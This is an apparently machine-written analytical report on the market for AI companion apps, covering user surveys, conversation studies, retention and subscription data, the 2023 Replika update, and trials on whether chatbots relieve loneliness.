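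Many users have a human partner. In the Character.AI sample, 59.5 percent were in a romantic relationship. Single users were about five percentage points less likely than the rest to name companionship as their main purpose, after adjusting for age, sex and number of close friends and relatives. Willoughby and colleagues found that just over 17 percent of married people chatted often with a romantic AI, a higher share than among people who were dating. They didn't survey single people, so their results can't show whether having a partner makes this kind of use more or less likely.

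Zhang and colleagues found that users with fewer friends and relatives they could talk to about private matters were slightly more likely to name companionship as their main purpose. But the number of these confidants, together with age, sex, relationship status and time on the app, explained only about 3 percent of the variation between users. Being single was only weakly related to having few confidants, which may be why relationship status is a poor guide to who wants an AI for company.

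The 2026 survey of children found a stronger link with loneliness. Among children who used AI every day, 54 percent felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33 percent of those who used it less than once a month or never. Forty-five percent of the lonelier AI users had discussed their feelings or problems with it, but so had 31 percent of those who were rarely or never lonely. A single survey can't show whether loneliness leads to AI use, whether AI use leads to loneliness, or whether companions relieve it.

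All these surveys cover the United States, so their age and relationship patterns may not hold for users of Zeta in South Korea or Maoxiang in China.

### The reasons users give

Entertainment is the most common reason teenage users give for using AI companions. When Robb and Mann let them pick up to three reasons, 30 percent chose entertainment and 28 percent chose curiosity about the technology. Eighteen percent wanted advice, 17 percent liked having someone always available, and 14 percent liked not being judged. Only 6 percent said companions helped them feel less lonely. Boys were more likely than girls to choose entertainment (37 percent versus 24 percent).

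No single reason applied to as many as a third of users, which suggests that companions serve several modest purposes. Curiosity is the reason most likely to fade. If many of the 28 percent who cited it had no other reason, some of the use in that survey was probably temporary.

A third of these teenage users had at least once taken an important or serious matter to a companion instead of a person. About half of them had done so only once or twice, and 80 percent of all users spent more time with friends than with companions. Teenagers may therefore usually open the apps for entertainment and only occasionally use them for serious matters.

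Among partnered adults who used romantic AI companions, 68 percent believed that the AI enhanced their real-life relationships, but 54 percent said they used it to replace specific human relationships. Some must have agreed with both statements. For example, a person might use an AI to rehearse a difficult talk with a spouse and to replace a friend who has moved away.

Zhang and colleagues asked Character.AI users to choose a single main purpose for using the app from productivity, entertainment, social or relational use, curiosity and "other". Only 11.8 percent chose social or relational use, which the researchers call companionship. Taken alone, this would suggest that most people use the best-known companion app mainly for something other than companionship.

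### What the conversations contain

The same study collected conversations, which give a different impression. Of the 1,131 participants, 237 donated chat histories containing 4,664 sessions and about 465,000 messages. One language model summarised each session and another classified the summary. Three people checked samples of the classifications and agreed with the model 93 percent of the time on average.

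Emotional and social support appeared in 80.3 percent of sessions, romantic or intimate role play in 68.0 percent, and "risky and dark" role play, which involved illicit or taboo scenes, in 30.7 percent. Sessions could fall into more than one group. The paper's text describes these as shares of all donated sessions, but its chart covers conversations related to companionship, so the shares of all sessions may be lower.

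This kind of conversation is far less common with general assistants. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), a study by OpenAI researchers and outside economists, used a model to sort messages into 24 topics. Relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9 percent of messages, according to forklightning, the newsletter of co-author David Deming. Games and role play made up 0.4 percent, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*.

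Deming contrasts this result with a Harvard Business Review article that named therapy and companionship as the top use of generative AI. The article drew on posts from forums such as Reddit and Quora. People are more likely to post about an AI that helped them through a divorce than about one that corrected their spelling, so forums are a poor guide to how common each use is.

OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* classes 11 percent of use as "expressing", meaning the user is neither asking for information nor getting a task done. This category includes personal reflection, exploration and play, so only part of it resembles companionship.

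Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) covers about 4.5 million conversations with Claude. Anthropic classed 2.9 percent as "affective", meaning the user had an emotional or psychological need, such as relationship advice, coaching, counselling or company. Most of these conversations were about interpersonal advice and coaching. Companionship and role play together made up less than 0.5 percent of all conversations.

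| Service | What the study counted | Personal or emotional talk | Role play | Romance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | Donated sessions | 80.3% emotional and social support | – | 68.0% romantic or intimate role play |
| ChatGPT | Messages | 1.9% relationships and personal reflection | 0.4%, including games | – |
| Claude | Conversations | 2.9% affective, mostly advice and coaching | under 0.5%, including companionship | under 0.1% romantic or sexual role play |

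The gap between Character.AI and the assistants is real, but the methods exaggerate it. Before counting affective conversations, Anthropic removed those in which people were writing stories or fictional dialogue. It also counted a chat as role play only if the user sent at least four messages. Much of what people do on Character.AI is a form of storytelling, so the same rules might have removed many of its sessions. Anthropic also trains Claude to discourage romantic role play, so Claude's low figure reflects what the product allows as well as what people want.

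On a service that handles 2.5 billion messages a day, the 1.9 percent about relationships and personal reflection come to about 48 million, and the 0.4 percent about games and role play come to 10 million. Most of the first group may be requests for advice rather than company.

Anthropic's newer study, *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 from different users. In about 6 percent, people asked what they should do in their own lives. Health made up 27 percent of these requests, careers 26 percent, relationships 12 percent and personal finance 11 percent. Relationship advice therefore accounted for about 0.7 percent of the conversations. The 6 percent is not directly comparable to the earlier 2.9 percent, because the new category includes questions about debts and job offers and leaves out people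 who just want to talk.

### Why stated reasons and conversations differ

The way a question is worded can change the answer, even among the same people. Only 11.8 percent of the Character.AI users chose companionship as their main purpose, but 51.0 percent used words such as "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner" when asked to describe their relationship with the characters. Among those who had chosen another main purpose, 46.8 percent did so. The first question allowed only one answer, so users who came mostly for fun but also felt attached could not report the attachment.

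The 51.0 percent from the second question probably overstates how many users in this sample saw their characters in personal terms, and is better read as an upper estimate. Participants had to give a few keywords and were shown "friend, system, partner, tool" as examples. Two of the four suggest a relationship, and a participant in a hurry could copy one. The 11.8 percent is a reasonable estimate of how many users in the sample came mainly for company.

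Fiction also makes it hard to tell why people use companions. Among the donors who named entertainment as their main purpose, 80 percent had at least one conversation involving emotional support, and 79 percent had one involving romance. But these may be part of a story, as when a user plays a frightened knight comforted by an old wizard. In one session that the researchers give as an example of emotional support, the user asks a "wise and experienced being" for the strength to carry on a legacy during a conflict. The user may be describing real troubles through a story or just playing out a fantasy scene, and a short summary isn't enough to tell which.

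Zhang and colleagues accept that companion-like talk in role play may be part of the story rather than a lasting relationship. Made-up scenes can still produce real feelings, as when readers grieve over a character in a novel. The participants' answers about losing access resemble what people might say about a favourite television series. On a scale from 1 to 7, they averaged 5.0 for being sorry if the characters were no longer available, but only 3.6 for feeling out of touch after a while without them.

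The model classed at least one conversation as companionship for 92.9 percent of donors. Counting people this way also produces high figures, even when such conversations are a small share of the total. The average donor shared about 20 sessions. If one session in ten were companionship, distributed at random, 88 percent of people with 20 sessions would have at least one (1 − 0.9²⁰). The 92.9 percent therefore shows that companion-like talk is widespread among users, but not that it takes up most of their time.

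Donors may not have been typical either. They chose which conversations to donate, and they were more willing than other participants to tell chatbots personal things. They might have held back the most embarrassing chats, which would make the share of romantic chats too low, or donated the ones that meant most to them, which would make the share of emotional chats too high.

Purposes can also change during a conversation. Anthropic found that long conversations with Claude that began as counselling or coaching occasionally turned into companionship. Someone who opens an app to pass the time can end up talking about a parent's illness. That conversation would correctly count as entertainment in a survey of users' main reasons and as emotional support when labelled by a classifier.

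Some people may also prefer not to admit that they want company from a machine. Among the partnered adults who often used romantic companions, 30 percent said their partner knew nothing about it. An anonymous survey reduces the embarrassment but may not remove it, particularly when respondents can choose "entertainment" instead. Embarrassment would make the reported rate of use for companionship too low, while careless answers in online panels would raise it.

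Surveys of the public count people, while the studies of ChatGPT and Claude count messages or conversations. If one in five users wrote to a chatbot about personal matters in a tenth of their messages, a survey would count 20 percent of users, but those messages would make up only 2 percent of the total. Pew's finding that a tenth of adults get emotional support from chatbots is therefore compatible with the finding that 1.9 percent of ChatGPT messages are about relationships and personal reflection.

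## Do users stay once the novelty wears off?

Most people who try an AI companion app probably leave within weeks. A minority stays for a year or more, and some of them become deeply attached to one character. No public data show how large that minority is or whether it is growing.

### What a fad would look like

A fad app gets a surge of downloads from curious people, but each group of new users shrinks until hardly anyone is left. The app therefore needs more and more newcomers to maintain its total, and revenue falls soon after they become scarce. An app with lasting demand also loses many users early, because curious people try it too. But the losses slow down, and some of each group become regular users who keep paying when downloads fall.

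Total user numbers can hide the difference between a lasting app and a fading one for a long time. For example, two hypothetical apps might both keep 20 percent of new users into the second month. For simplicity, assume the lasting app never loses any of those 20 percent. The fading app loses four-fifths of its remaining users every month, so 100 new users become 20, then 4, then fewer than one. The lasting app gains 100,000 new users a month, and the fading app's developer buys enough advertising to match its total number of users.

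| Month | Lasting app, thousands (new + remaining = total) | Fading app, thousands (new + remaining = total) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 + 0 = 100 | 100 + 0 = 100 |
| 6 | 100 + 100 = 200 | 164 + 36 = 200 |
| 12 | 100 + 220 = 320 | 260 + 60 = 320 |
| 13 | 50 + 240 = 290 | 50 + 64 = 114 |
| 18 | 50 + 290 = 340 | 50 + 13 = 63 |

For a year the two apps have the same monthly active users and the same 30-day retention. In month 13, the number of new users drops to 50,000 on both. The lasting app loses 9 percent of its users and then starts growing again, while the fading app loses almost two-thirds at once. The only warning in the first year was that the number of new users the fading app needed each month rose from 100,000 to 260,000.

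Growth that coincides with record downloads is weak evidence that users stay. DigitalToday reports that monthly downloads of Zeta, the Korean role-play app, reached about 400,000 in March 2026, the most since its launch. Zeta had expanded into Japan and had the largest share of TikTok ad exposure of any generative AI app that quarter, so we can't tell from its revenue growth how many earlier users remain. The number of people using both its app and its website rose by 157 percent in a year, faster than the number using only one of them. This is slightly better evidence because using both suggests a habit, although some of these people may also be new.

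AI companion apps have not yet gone through a long drop in new users, so we don't yet know whether their revenue would hold up through one. Revenue has been growing much faster than the number of users, which is hard to explain by curious newcomers alone. But higher prices or a few heavy spenders could also explain this.

### How novelty faded in experiments

In an early test, Emmelyn Croes and Marjolijn Antheunis of Tilburg University had 118 people, mostly students, hold seven conversations over three weeks with Mitsuku, a chatbot that had won the Loebner Prize for social chatbots four times. Participants enjoyed meeting Mitsuku, but their enthusiasm fell with each further conversation, and they never felt much friendship. In van Zundert's *Interview on chatbots* (2019), the researchers attributed this to Mitsuku repeating itself, barely remembering earlier chats and sometimes giving incomprehensible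 answers.

Mitsuku's failure shows how quickly novelty can wear off, but it is a poor guide to current apps. They run on language models developed since then, repeat themselves less and usually make sense. Even before ChatGPT, interviews with 25 Replika users over 12 weeks gave a more favourable picture. Users formed relationships with the chatbot gradually, helped by the variety of things they could do with it, though technical faults and unpredictable behaviour could end those relationships. The study probably missed the most casual users, who are unlikely to agree to 12 weeks of interviews.

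Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran the most informative experiment, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They adjusted a language model's internal activity to produce five versions, from cold and formal to very warm. The versions differed in how "relationship-seeking" they were, meaning how much they joked, simulated emotion, talked about themselves and showed interest in the user. The researchers then randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one version, for conversations of 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. In a parallel trial, another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

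In the first conversation, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the gap was only 4 points. It narrowed partly because ratings of the cold versions rose by 0.19 points a session. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points a session, or about 3 points in all. The novelty faded, but participants were far from tired of the AI after a month.

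Meanwhile, participants increasingly wanted to continue. Each week they reported more sadness when conversations ended, and their sadness increased faster with the warm versions. Much of the increase came in the final week, when they were about to lose access. At the end, those who had talked to a warm version were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, by about 6 points on a 100-point scale. A single conversation had no such effect a month later.

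Kirk and colleagues also let participants take extra time at the end to say goodbye to the AI. Forty-four percent did so, and the odds were twice as high after a month of conversations as after a single conversation. The researchers did not assign people to the two trials at random, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gap.

Individual reactions varied a good deal:

| Change over the month | Share of participants |
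|---|---|
| Liked the AI more and wanted it more | 45.2% |
| Wanted it more but liked it less | 23.0% |
| Liked it less and wanted it less | 18.1% |
| Liked it more without wanting it more | 13.8% |

Liking for the AI rose among 59 percent of participants, and wanting rose among 68 percent. Kirk and colleagues see the 23 percent who wanted the AI more while liking it less as showing early signs of dependency. This group is a reason not to rely on enjoyment ratings to forecast retention, because people may keep using something they enjoy less.

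Giving the AI access to a participant's earlier conversations did not make it more engaging or likeable, although participants clearly noticed the difference. A month of short chats may have been too little time for shared history to become valuable. Still, the result is a problem for developers who sell better memory, and it casts doubt on the idea that poor memory was a main reason Mitsuku failed.

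None of these experiments measured whether people would return by choice. The participants had agreed to a schedule, and 89 percent of those in the month-long trial completed it. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), a trial of 183 people with 21 days of daily use, only 15 percent dropped out. An app that kept 85 percent of its new users for three weeks would be extraordinary, but people who finish a study may be doing so because they promised the researchers they would.

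### Character.AI users a year later

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the longest study of voluntary use, surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and contacted them again about a year later. Of the 439 who answered, 331 (75 percent) still used the app.

The true figure is probably lower, because people who have given up an app have less reason to answer a survey about it. The share of the original group that stayed could be anywhere from 28 percent, if everyone who didn't answer had stopped, to 91 percent, if they had all continued. Even 28 percent after a year would mean losing an average of about 10 percent of the remaining users each month, which is slow for new app users.

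But these participants were already users when the study began. The team's earlier Character.AI survey included only people who had been on the app for more than a month, so most people who were only curious would have left before the survey. The follow-up suggests that many established users stay for a long time, but it can't show how many newcomers become established users.

Heavy early use was the best predictor of staying. Each one-unit increase in the intensity of use at the start nearly doubled the odds that a person was still a user a year later. Neither naming companionship as the main purpose nor confiding in the chatbot made a measurable difference. The study should have had a fair chance of detecting a large difference in loyalty between people who came for company and people who came for fun.

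Those who stayed came to describe their use in more social terms. At the start, 173 of the 331 described their relationship with the chatbots in a way that suggested companionship, and a year later 217 did. This increase does not show that any one kind of bond deepened. The share who called the AI a supportive companion, for instance, rose only from 40 to 42 percent.

### How many newcomers return

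Sensor Tower estimates how well apps keep new users, but little of its data on AI companions is public. DatingNews reports that Sensor Tower's 2026 research found stronger early retention for dating apps than for AI companions, but it gives no numbers for either. Huang's public summary of the same research gives minutes of use for general assistants but no retention figures for companions.

According to the analytics firm Adjust, 26 percent of new dating app users in 2025 opened the app again on day 1 after installing it, 12 percent on day 7 and 6 percent on day 30. If companion apps do worse, they keep fewer than 6 of every 100 new users for a month. This inference is rough, since the two firms may cover different apps and "early" may refer to the first few days.

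Retention looked better three years ago, when Huang (2023) wrote in *AI is Taking over* that relationship chatbots had high retention rates and seemed promising for the long term. Apps may have become worse at keeping users since then, but the growing number of apps could also lower retention. If someone installs five companion apps and keeps one, average retention across the five is 20 percent, even though that person still uses a companion app. Low retention per app can therefore overstate how many people stop using companion apps altogether.

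The best public figures for a single product come from Bside, a mobile game in which players create and raise an AI character. Zhu (2026), in *Retention in an AI Companion Game Deconstructed*, reports that in July 2026 about 60 percent of new users returned on day 1 and about 25 percent on day 7. A launch in Japan that month lifted the numbers, and Zhu co-founded the company behind Bside, which gives him or her an interest in presenting it well. Bside has been on phones only since March 2026, and Zhu gives no day-30 figure.

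| Product | Day 1 | Day 7 | Day 30 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile apps of all kinds | 26% | 11–13% | – | Zhu |
| Dating apps, 2025 | 26% | 12% | 6% | Adjust |
| Bside, July 2026 | about 60% | about 25% | – | Zhu |
| Finch, a wellness app with a virtual pet (estimate) | 54% | 37% | – | Zhu |

Zhu thinks most companion apps struggle to match the general benchmarks because they rely on conversation. In July, 41 percent of Bside's monthly users never opened the chat. Players were 5.4 percentage points more likely to be back a week after a day when they took their character on an "adventure", a branching story, than a week after a day when they chatted. Zhu concedes that adventures may attract the keenest players. Zhu also says retention is exceptionally high among a small group of Bside users who only chat, but gives no figure.

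If that pattern holds elsewhere, conversation keeps a few devoted users, while most people need something else to do. Finch, which has a virtual pet, is consistent with this, since its estimated day-7 retention is higher than Bside's. But Bside attracts people who want a game, so people who download an app to talk may not share its users' indifference to chat.

*Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* found that British visitors to romantic and sexual companion sites return less and spend less time per session than visitors to companion sites that mix romance with coaching and support. The study suggests that the romantic and sexual products may not yet be good enough to meet the demand. People may also want sexual role play only now and then, in which case better products would change little.

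Some of the other figures in circulation shouldn't count as evidence. *Retention Benchmarks for AI Companion Apps* (2026), a blog post by the vendor Kapex, puts day-30 retention at 5 to 15 percent, citing unnamed analyses of data from Sensor Tower and others. The range is plausible, but readers can't trace it to any measurement.

### Sora and the dating apps

People downloaded OpenAI's video app Sora more than 12 million times, but a16z (2025) put its day-30 retention below 8 percent, compared with over 30 percent for the best consumer apps. Many people evidently tried it out of curiosity, made a few clips and lost interest.

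By that standard, the average dating app does no better, keeping only 6 percent of new users for a month. Yet dating apps are no longer a novelty and still earn far more than companion apps. People leave a dating app when they meet someone or grow tired of it. Many come back when they are single again, and each year more people become old enough to start looking for a partner. A category can last even if most new users leave within a month, as long as people return and new ones have the same need.

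Whether people return to a companion app may depend on why they left. Those who leave because they have seen what a chatbot can do would have little reason to return, like Sora's users. But people who leave because a lonely period has passed or a story has ended may come back when they are lonely again or want a new story. Day-30 figures can't be used to distinguish these groups, but counting the former users who return after six months or a year would help.

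### How long subscribers pay

The data on paying customers are better. RevenueCat's *State of Subscription Apps 2026* (2026) draws on more than 115,000 apps that use the company's subscription software. It doesn't report companion apps separately, but they would fall into its AI group, which also includes photo editors, writing tools and other chatbots. AI apps earned 41 percent more per paying customer than other apps but lost subscribers 30 percent faster.

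| Type of app | Monthly plans still active after a year | Annual plans still active after a year |
|---|---|---|
| AI apps | 6.1% | 21.1% |
| AI apps with high retention | 10.9% | 30.7% |
| Other apps | 9.5% | 30.7% |

The monthly figure for AI apps comes from PPC Land, the annual one from E-Commerce Times' *AI Apps Generate Revenue but Struggle With Retention*, and the rest from Subscription Insider's *AI Apps Earn 41% More Per Payer but Churn 30% Faster* (2026). If 6.1 percent of monthly subscriptions remain after a year, churn averages about 21 percent a month. That is close to the 20 percent assumed for the invented app in the opening section, where the average subscription lasted five months.

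Churn is heaviest early in the year. In the high-retention group, 57.9 percent of monthly subscriptions renewed the first time. For 10.9 percent to remain at the end of the year, an average of about 86 percent must have renewed each month after that. In the low-retention group, only 30.2 percent renewed the first time. A large early loss followed by slower ones is what we would expect if demand were lasting, but the better apps still lose about 14 percent of their remaining subscribers each month, which is high.

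The high-retention group suggests that AI apps can do as well as others, as Subscription Insider says, but this compares the best AI apps with typical apps of other kinds. RevenueCat also counts subscriptions, not people, so it records a customer who switches from a monthly to an annual plan as a loss. Failed payments, rather than lost interest, cause 31 percent of cancellations on Google Play and 14 percent on Apple's App Store.

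It isn't clear whether companion apps retain users better or worse than the average AI app. RevenueCat attributes part of AI apps' retention problem to products that people need only once, such as professional headshot generators. Companion apps are meant for continuing use, so they should do better on that count, but they are also easy to stop using. PPC Land reports that, across all types of subscription app, 26 to 40 percent of people who chose to cancel said they didn't use the app enough.

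General assistants keep their paying users far longer. a16z reports that 68 percent of ChatGPT's paying users and 57 percent of Gemini's were still paying in month 12. These figures are not directly comparable with RevenueCat's, because they cover users of two leading products while RevenueCat's cover subscriptions to thousands of apps, but the gap is too wide for this difference to explain fully. Many subscribers rely on an assistant for work or study, which gives them a reason to keep paying after the novelty wears off.

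Free users are more likely to leave, even when an assistant is successful. The app data firm Apptopia (2026) estimates that the share of Claude's users who stopped using it within 30 days fell from 55 to 46 percent. Claude was one of the fastest-growing assistants in 2026, so a product can lose almost half its users within a month and still be in strong demand.

### When Replika's characters changed

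On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika's maker, Luka, to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Luka then removed erotic role play, a paid feature, worldwide and without warning, and characters that had flirted with users began replying "let's change the subject".

*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) examined 12,793 posts by 3,784 people in Reddit's Replika communities from January and February 2023. After the update, the number of posts rose from 93 to 374 a day, and the share that a language model classed as negative rose from about 25 to 38 percent. There was no similar shift in the same period of 2022 or after another Replika update in June 2023. The number of posts that mentioned mental health problems rose from 4 to 63.

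Much of the reaction resembled mourning more than annoyance at a missing feature. Two of the researchers read 100 of the posts the model had labelled as sad. Sixty-five explicitly expressed sadness, and 40 linked it to losing their Replika altogether, even though the app still worked and the character kept its name. De Freitas and colleagues conclude that users felt the character had become someone else.

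They also asked 120 Replika users to imagine losing various things for good. On a 100-point scale, participants rated their expected mourning at 64 for Replika, 75 for a pet and 47 for a favourite brand. They expected to mourn Replika more than their favourite app, but not to be more disappointed by losing it. This attachment should make people slow to leave, since a rival app can't offer the same character, even if it offers a better one.

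The episode also shows how a company can lose the benefit of that attachment. The number of posts mentioning refunds rose from 3 to 321. On 24 March, Luka let everyone who had joined before February restore the earlier version of their character. The posts don't show how many subscribers cancelled in the meantime or how many came back, and only Luka has a complete record.

Similar reactions have followed changes to other products. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists 30 such changes on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026. Expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal feelings increased on Reddit as soon as the changes began. But apart from shutdowns and losses of access, the paper includes only changes with a documented negative reaction, so it can't show how often users accept a change calmly.

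Three of the 19 platforms were general assistants. People can evidently become attached to a character without using a companion app. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, some users grieved for it as a friend. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) reports that De Freitas and colleagues have since studied the launch of GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o, alongside the Replika case.

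Users' need for a companion can outlast the company that provides it. Do and colleagues describe a survey of 58 users of Soulmate, a companion app that shut down. Many of them tried to rebuild their companion on another platform, so other companies may have gained Soulmate's customers.

### Can a devoted minority support a market?

Most Replika users could have left without saying anything, even though some expressed grief on Reddit. De Freitas and colleagues put Replika's active users at 2.5 million, so the 3,784 people who posted are about 0.15 percent of them. The researchers say their samples of Replika users aren't representative.

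Attachment was weaker but still noticeable in a broader group. In one experiment with 320 users of various companion apps, recruited from a paid research panel, about half imagined that an update had made their companion cold and distant, and the rest imagined an update that changed nothing. When the scenario offered no way back to the earlier version, the first group rated their expected mourning at 51 out of 100, and the second at 8. Most participants had no subscription, and more than half saw the AI as a friend. But participants were reacting to an imagined event, and a sample of current users leaves out everyone who tried an app and forgot about it.

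A small group of loyal users can still support a business. Suppose an app attracts 100,000 new users a month, and 97 percent of them soon leave while the other 3 percent stay for two years. After two years, it has 72,000 regular users (3,000 × 24). If half of them pay $10 a month, consumers spend $360,000 a month on the app.

If newcomers stop arriving, the regular users leave over the next two years rather than within weeks. Strong attachment slows a decline but can't prevent it, because the app still has to replace the regular users who leave. The number of loyal users an app can hold depends on how many people try it, how many of them become attached and how long they stay. Researchers know most about how long people already using Character.AI stay, and very little about how many people become attached after trying an app.

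A few companies have the missing figures. Sensor Tower could publish retention curves for companion apps over 12 months or longer, and RevenueCat could separate companion apps from the rest of its AI group. Luka has records going back to 2017, so it is best placed to show what happens after several years. It would need to report activity as well as payment, because Replika has sold lifetime subscriptions for about $300, the price of 15 monthly payments, and buyers count as subscribers even after they abandon the app.

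## Which needs does the demand rest on?

People use AI companions for relief from loneliness, for romance and sex, and to take part in fiction. These needs are much older than the apps, so none of them is likely to disappear. Researchers have mostly studied loneliness, and they find that a chat relieves it only briefly. There is stronger evidence that people pay for romance than for relief from loneliness. A rise in loneliness can't explain the growth in spending, because loneliness has barely risen since 2023.

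### What a chat does for loneliness

The best evidence that companions help with loneliness comes from six studies in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024). The idea for the research came from an interview with Replika's chief executive and her investors, who all said that people used the app because they were lonely and that it helped. In one experiment, participants rated their loneliness on a 100-point scale before and after spending 15 minutes on a single activity.

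| Activity | Participants | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatting with an AI companion | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Chatting with a person | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Using YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

The AI helped about as much as the person did. The drop was a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how much scores vary between people), which psychologists consider small. The drop for YouTube could be due to chance. With only about 50 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference between the AI and the person. The person was also a stranger from the same paid-task website.

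In another of the studies, people chatted with a companion for 15 minutes a day for a week. Their loneliness fell by about 6 points in an average session but by only about 1 point from one day to the next, so most of the relief had gone by the next session. A comparison group that only answered the loneliness questions also became less lonely, by about 1.4 points a day. The study therefore shows no lasting benefit from the chatbot beyond the relief during each session.

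How much a chatbot relieves loneliness depends heavily on how it talks. De Freitas and colleagues gave GPT-4 different instructions and tested the resulting chatbots on 1,381 people. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with a caring companion and by 2.1 points with a formal assistant. Participants felt far more "heard" by the companion, and feeling heard explained more of the difference than how competent the chatbot seemed. A developer can produce much of the effect with a page of instructions, so the effect is easy to copy.

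### Trials that lasted weeks

Longer trials have mostly found no lasting reduction in loneliness. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week trial with 296 first-semester university students. Each day, one group texted a randomly chosen fellow student, another chatted with a supportive AI called Sam, and a third wrote a one-sentence journal entry. Only those who texted a person became less lonely, by about 9 percent according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Sam lifted students' mood more than the journal did and expressed more empathy than the human partners, but it reduced loneliness no more than the journal did.

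This result is compatible with the 15-minute experiment, which measured how people felt straight after a chat rather than two weeks later. The comparison may have favoured the human partners. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review of this research, notes that participants had met their human partners briefly in person beforehand, and that it is unclear whether the chatbot remembered earlier chats. The UBC team thinks companions could be more valuable to isolated people, such as some elderly adults, than to students surrounded by potential friends.

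Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano of Princeton tested the commercial app Replika in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*. One group used Replika for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days, while the other played New York Times word games such as Wordle. The groups did not differ in loneliness. After one and two weeks, the Replika users reported a stronger wish for company and support than the word-game players did, but this difference had disappeared by the end of the study.

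Guingrich and Graziano also checked whether people kept going after the paid trial ended. Four weeks later, 22 percent of the Replika group said they had continued after the trial, and only 9 percent were still using the app. In the word-game group, 62 percent had continued and 40 percent were still playing. In the UBC trial, too, students who had texted a person were the most likely to keep going, ahead of the chatbot group. These participants had not gone looking for a companion, so they probably needed one less than people who download an app. Still, few of them became regular users after three weeks of daily use.

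The month-long British trial by Kirk and colleagues found no benefit to emotional or social health from a warm, relationship-seeking AI. Talking to it improved people's mood slightly more than talking to a cold one, but this advantage shrank over the weeks. Participants also felt less understood over time, especially by the warm versions. If feeling heard is what relieves loneliness, each chat may bring less relief after a month than at the start.

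### Heavier use and worse outcomes

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found a link between heavy use and loneliness. The researchers, from MIT and OpenAI, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each participant to text or one of two voice styles, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics.

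Average loneliness fell slightly over the month-long trial, but so did the time people spent socialising. Every group used ChatGPT, so the trial can't separate its effect from that of holidays or the season. People who spent more time with it each day ended up lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and socialised less, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. These differences were small, and the extra time may not have caused them, because participants chose how long to chat.

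The random assignment of topics gives firmer evidence about cause. People assigned to discuss personal matters ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics, although they were less dependent on the chatbot. Participants used the chatbot for about five minutes a day on average, and the heaviest user averaged 28 minutes. That is close to the 25 minutes a day estimated earlier for regular American users of companion apps, so "heavy" use in this trial may be ordinary use on a companion app.

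In a newer experiment, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead blocked 625 regular ChatGPT users from AI assistants for either two weeks or a single day. The two-week group became a tenth of a standard deviation less lonely than the one-day group and saw more people in person. The difference was still there two weeks after the block ended. About 8 percent of those who described how their social lives had changed said they had turned to people for help or conversation they would otherwise have sought from AI.

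Most of these participants used ChatGPT for work and other practical tasks, so the result shows that a chatbot can displace human contact even when the user isn't looking for company. It doesn't establish the effect of companion apps, which could displace more contact because people use them for company, or less if those people would otherwise have been alone.

### Why short-term relief and long-term loneliness can both occur

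Suppose a person's loneliness is 40 out of 100 every evening. A chat lowers it to 34, but by the next evening it is back at 40. After a month, a questionnaire would show no change, even though every chat helped. If the chats have also replaced a weekly meeting with friends, the evening score may have risen to 43, leaving the person lonelier than before even though each chat still brings relief.

Lonely people may also turn to chatbots more, which would produce the same link even if chatbots did no harm. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year and found some evidence that loneliness and chatbot use each predict the other. People who felt less connected on a broad measure of social connection later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not predict a loss of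 connection on that measure. More chatbot use did predict more loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation. Folk and Dunn call the analysis exploratory and urge caution.

In their year-long study of Character.AI users, Zhang and colleagues found that people whose use remained intense had lower wellbeing, mainly because they spent less time with other people in person. This fits the idea that chatbot use displaces time with people, but the researchers measured later chatbot use, time with people and wellbeing in the same follow-up survey. The same pattern would appear if users kept using the chatbot heavily because their friends had moved away.

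Findings about the loneliest users also conflict. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower wellbeing among people with small social networks who seek emotional support from companions. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large study of Japanese adults in which the link between companion use and wellbeing was most positive among the very lonely. Differences between the countries, the products or the people who choose to use companions might explain the conflict.

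Relief that wears off gives people a reason to come back, as with a painkiller. How long customers stay also depends on why app use is linked to loneliness. If the apps mainly attract people who are already lonely, customers will tend to stay until they make friends or meet a partner. If the apps displace human contact, they make users lonelier, and the heaviest users would be the slowest to leave. That would help companies keep customers but harm the users, which would give parents and regulators good reason to object.

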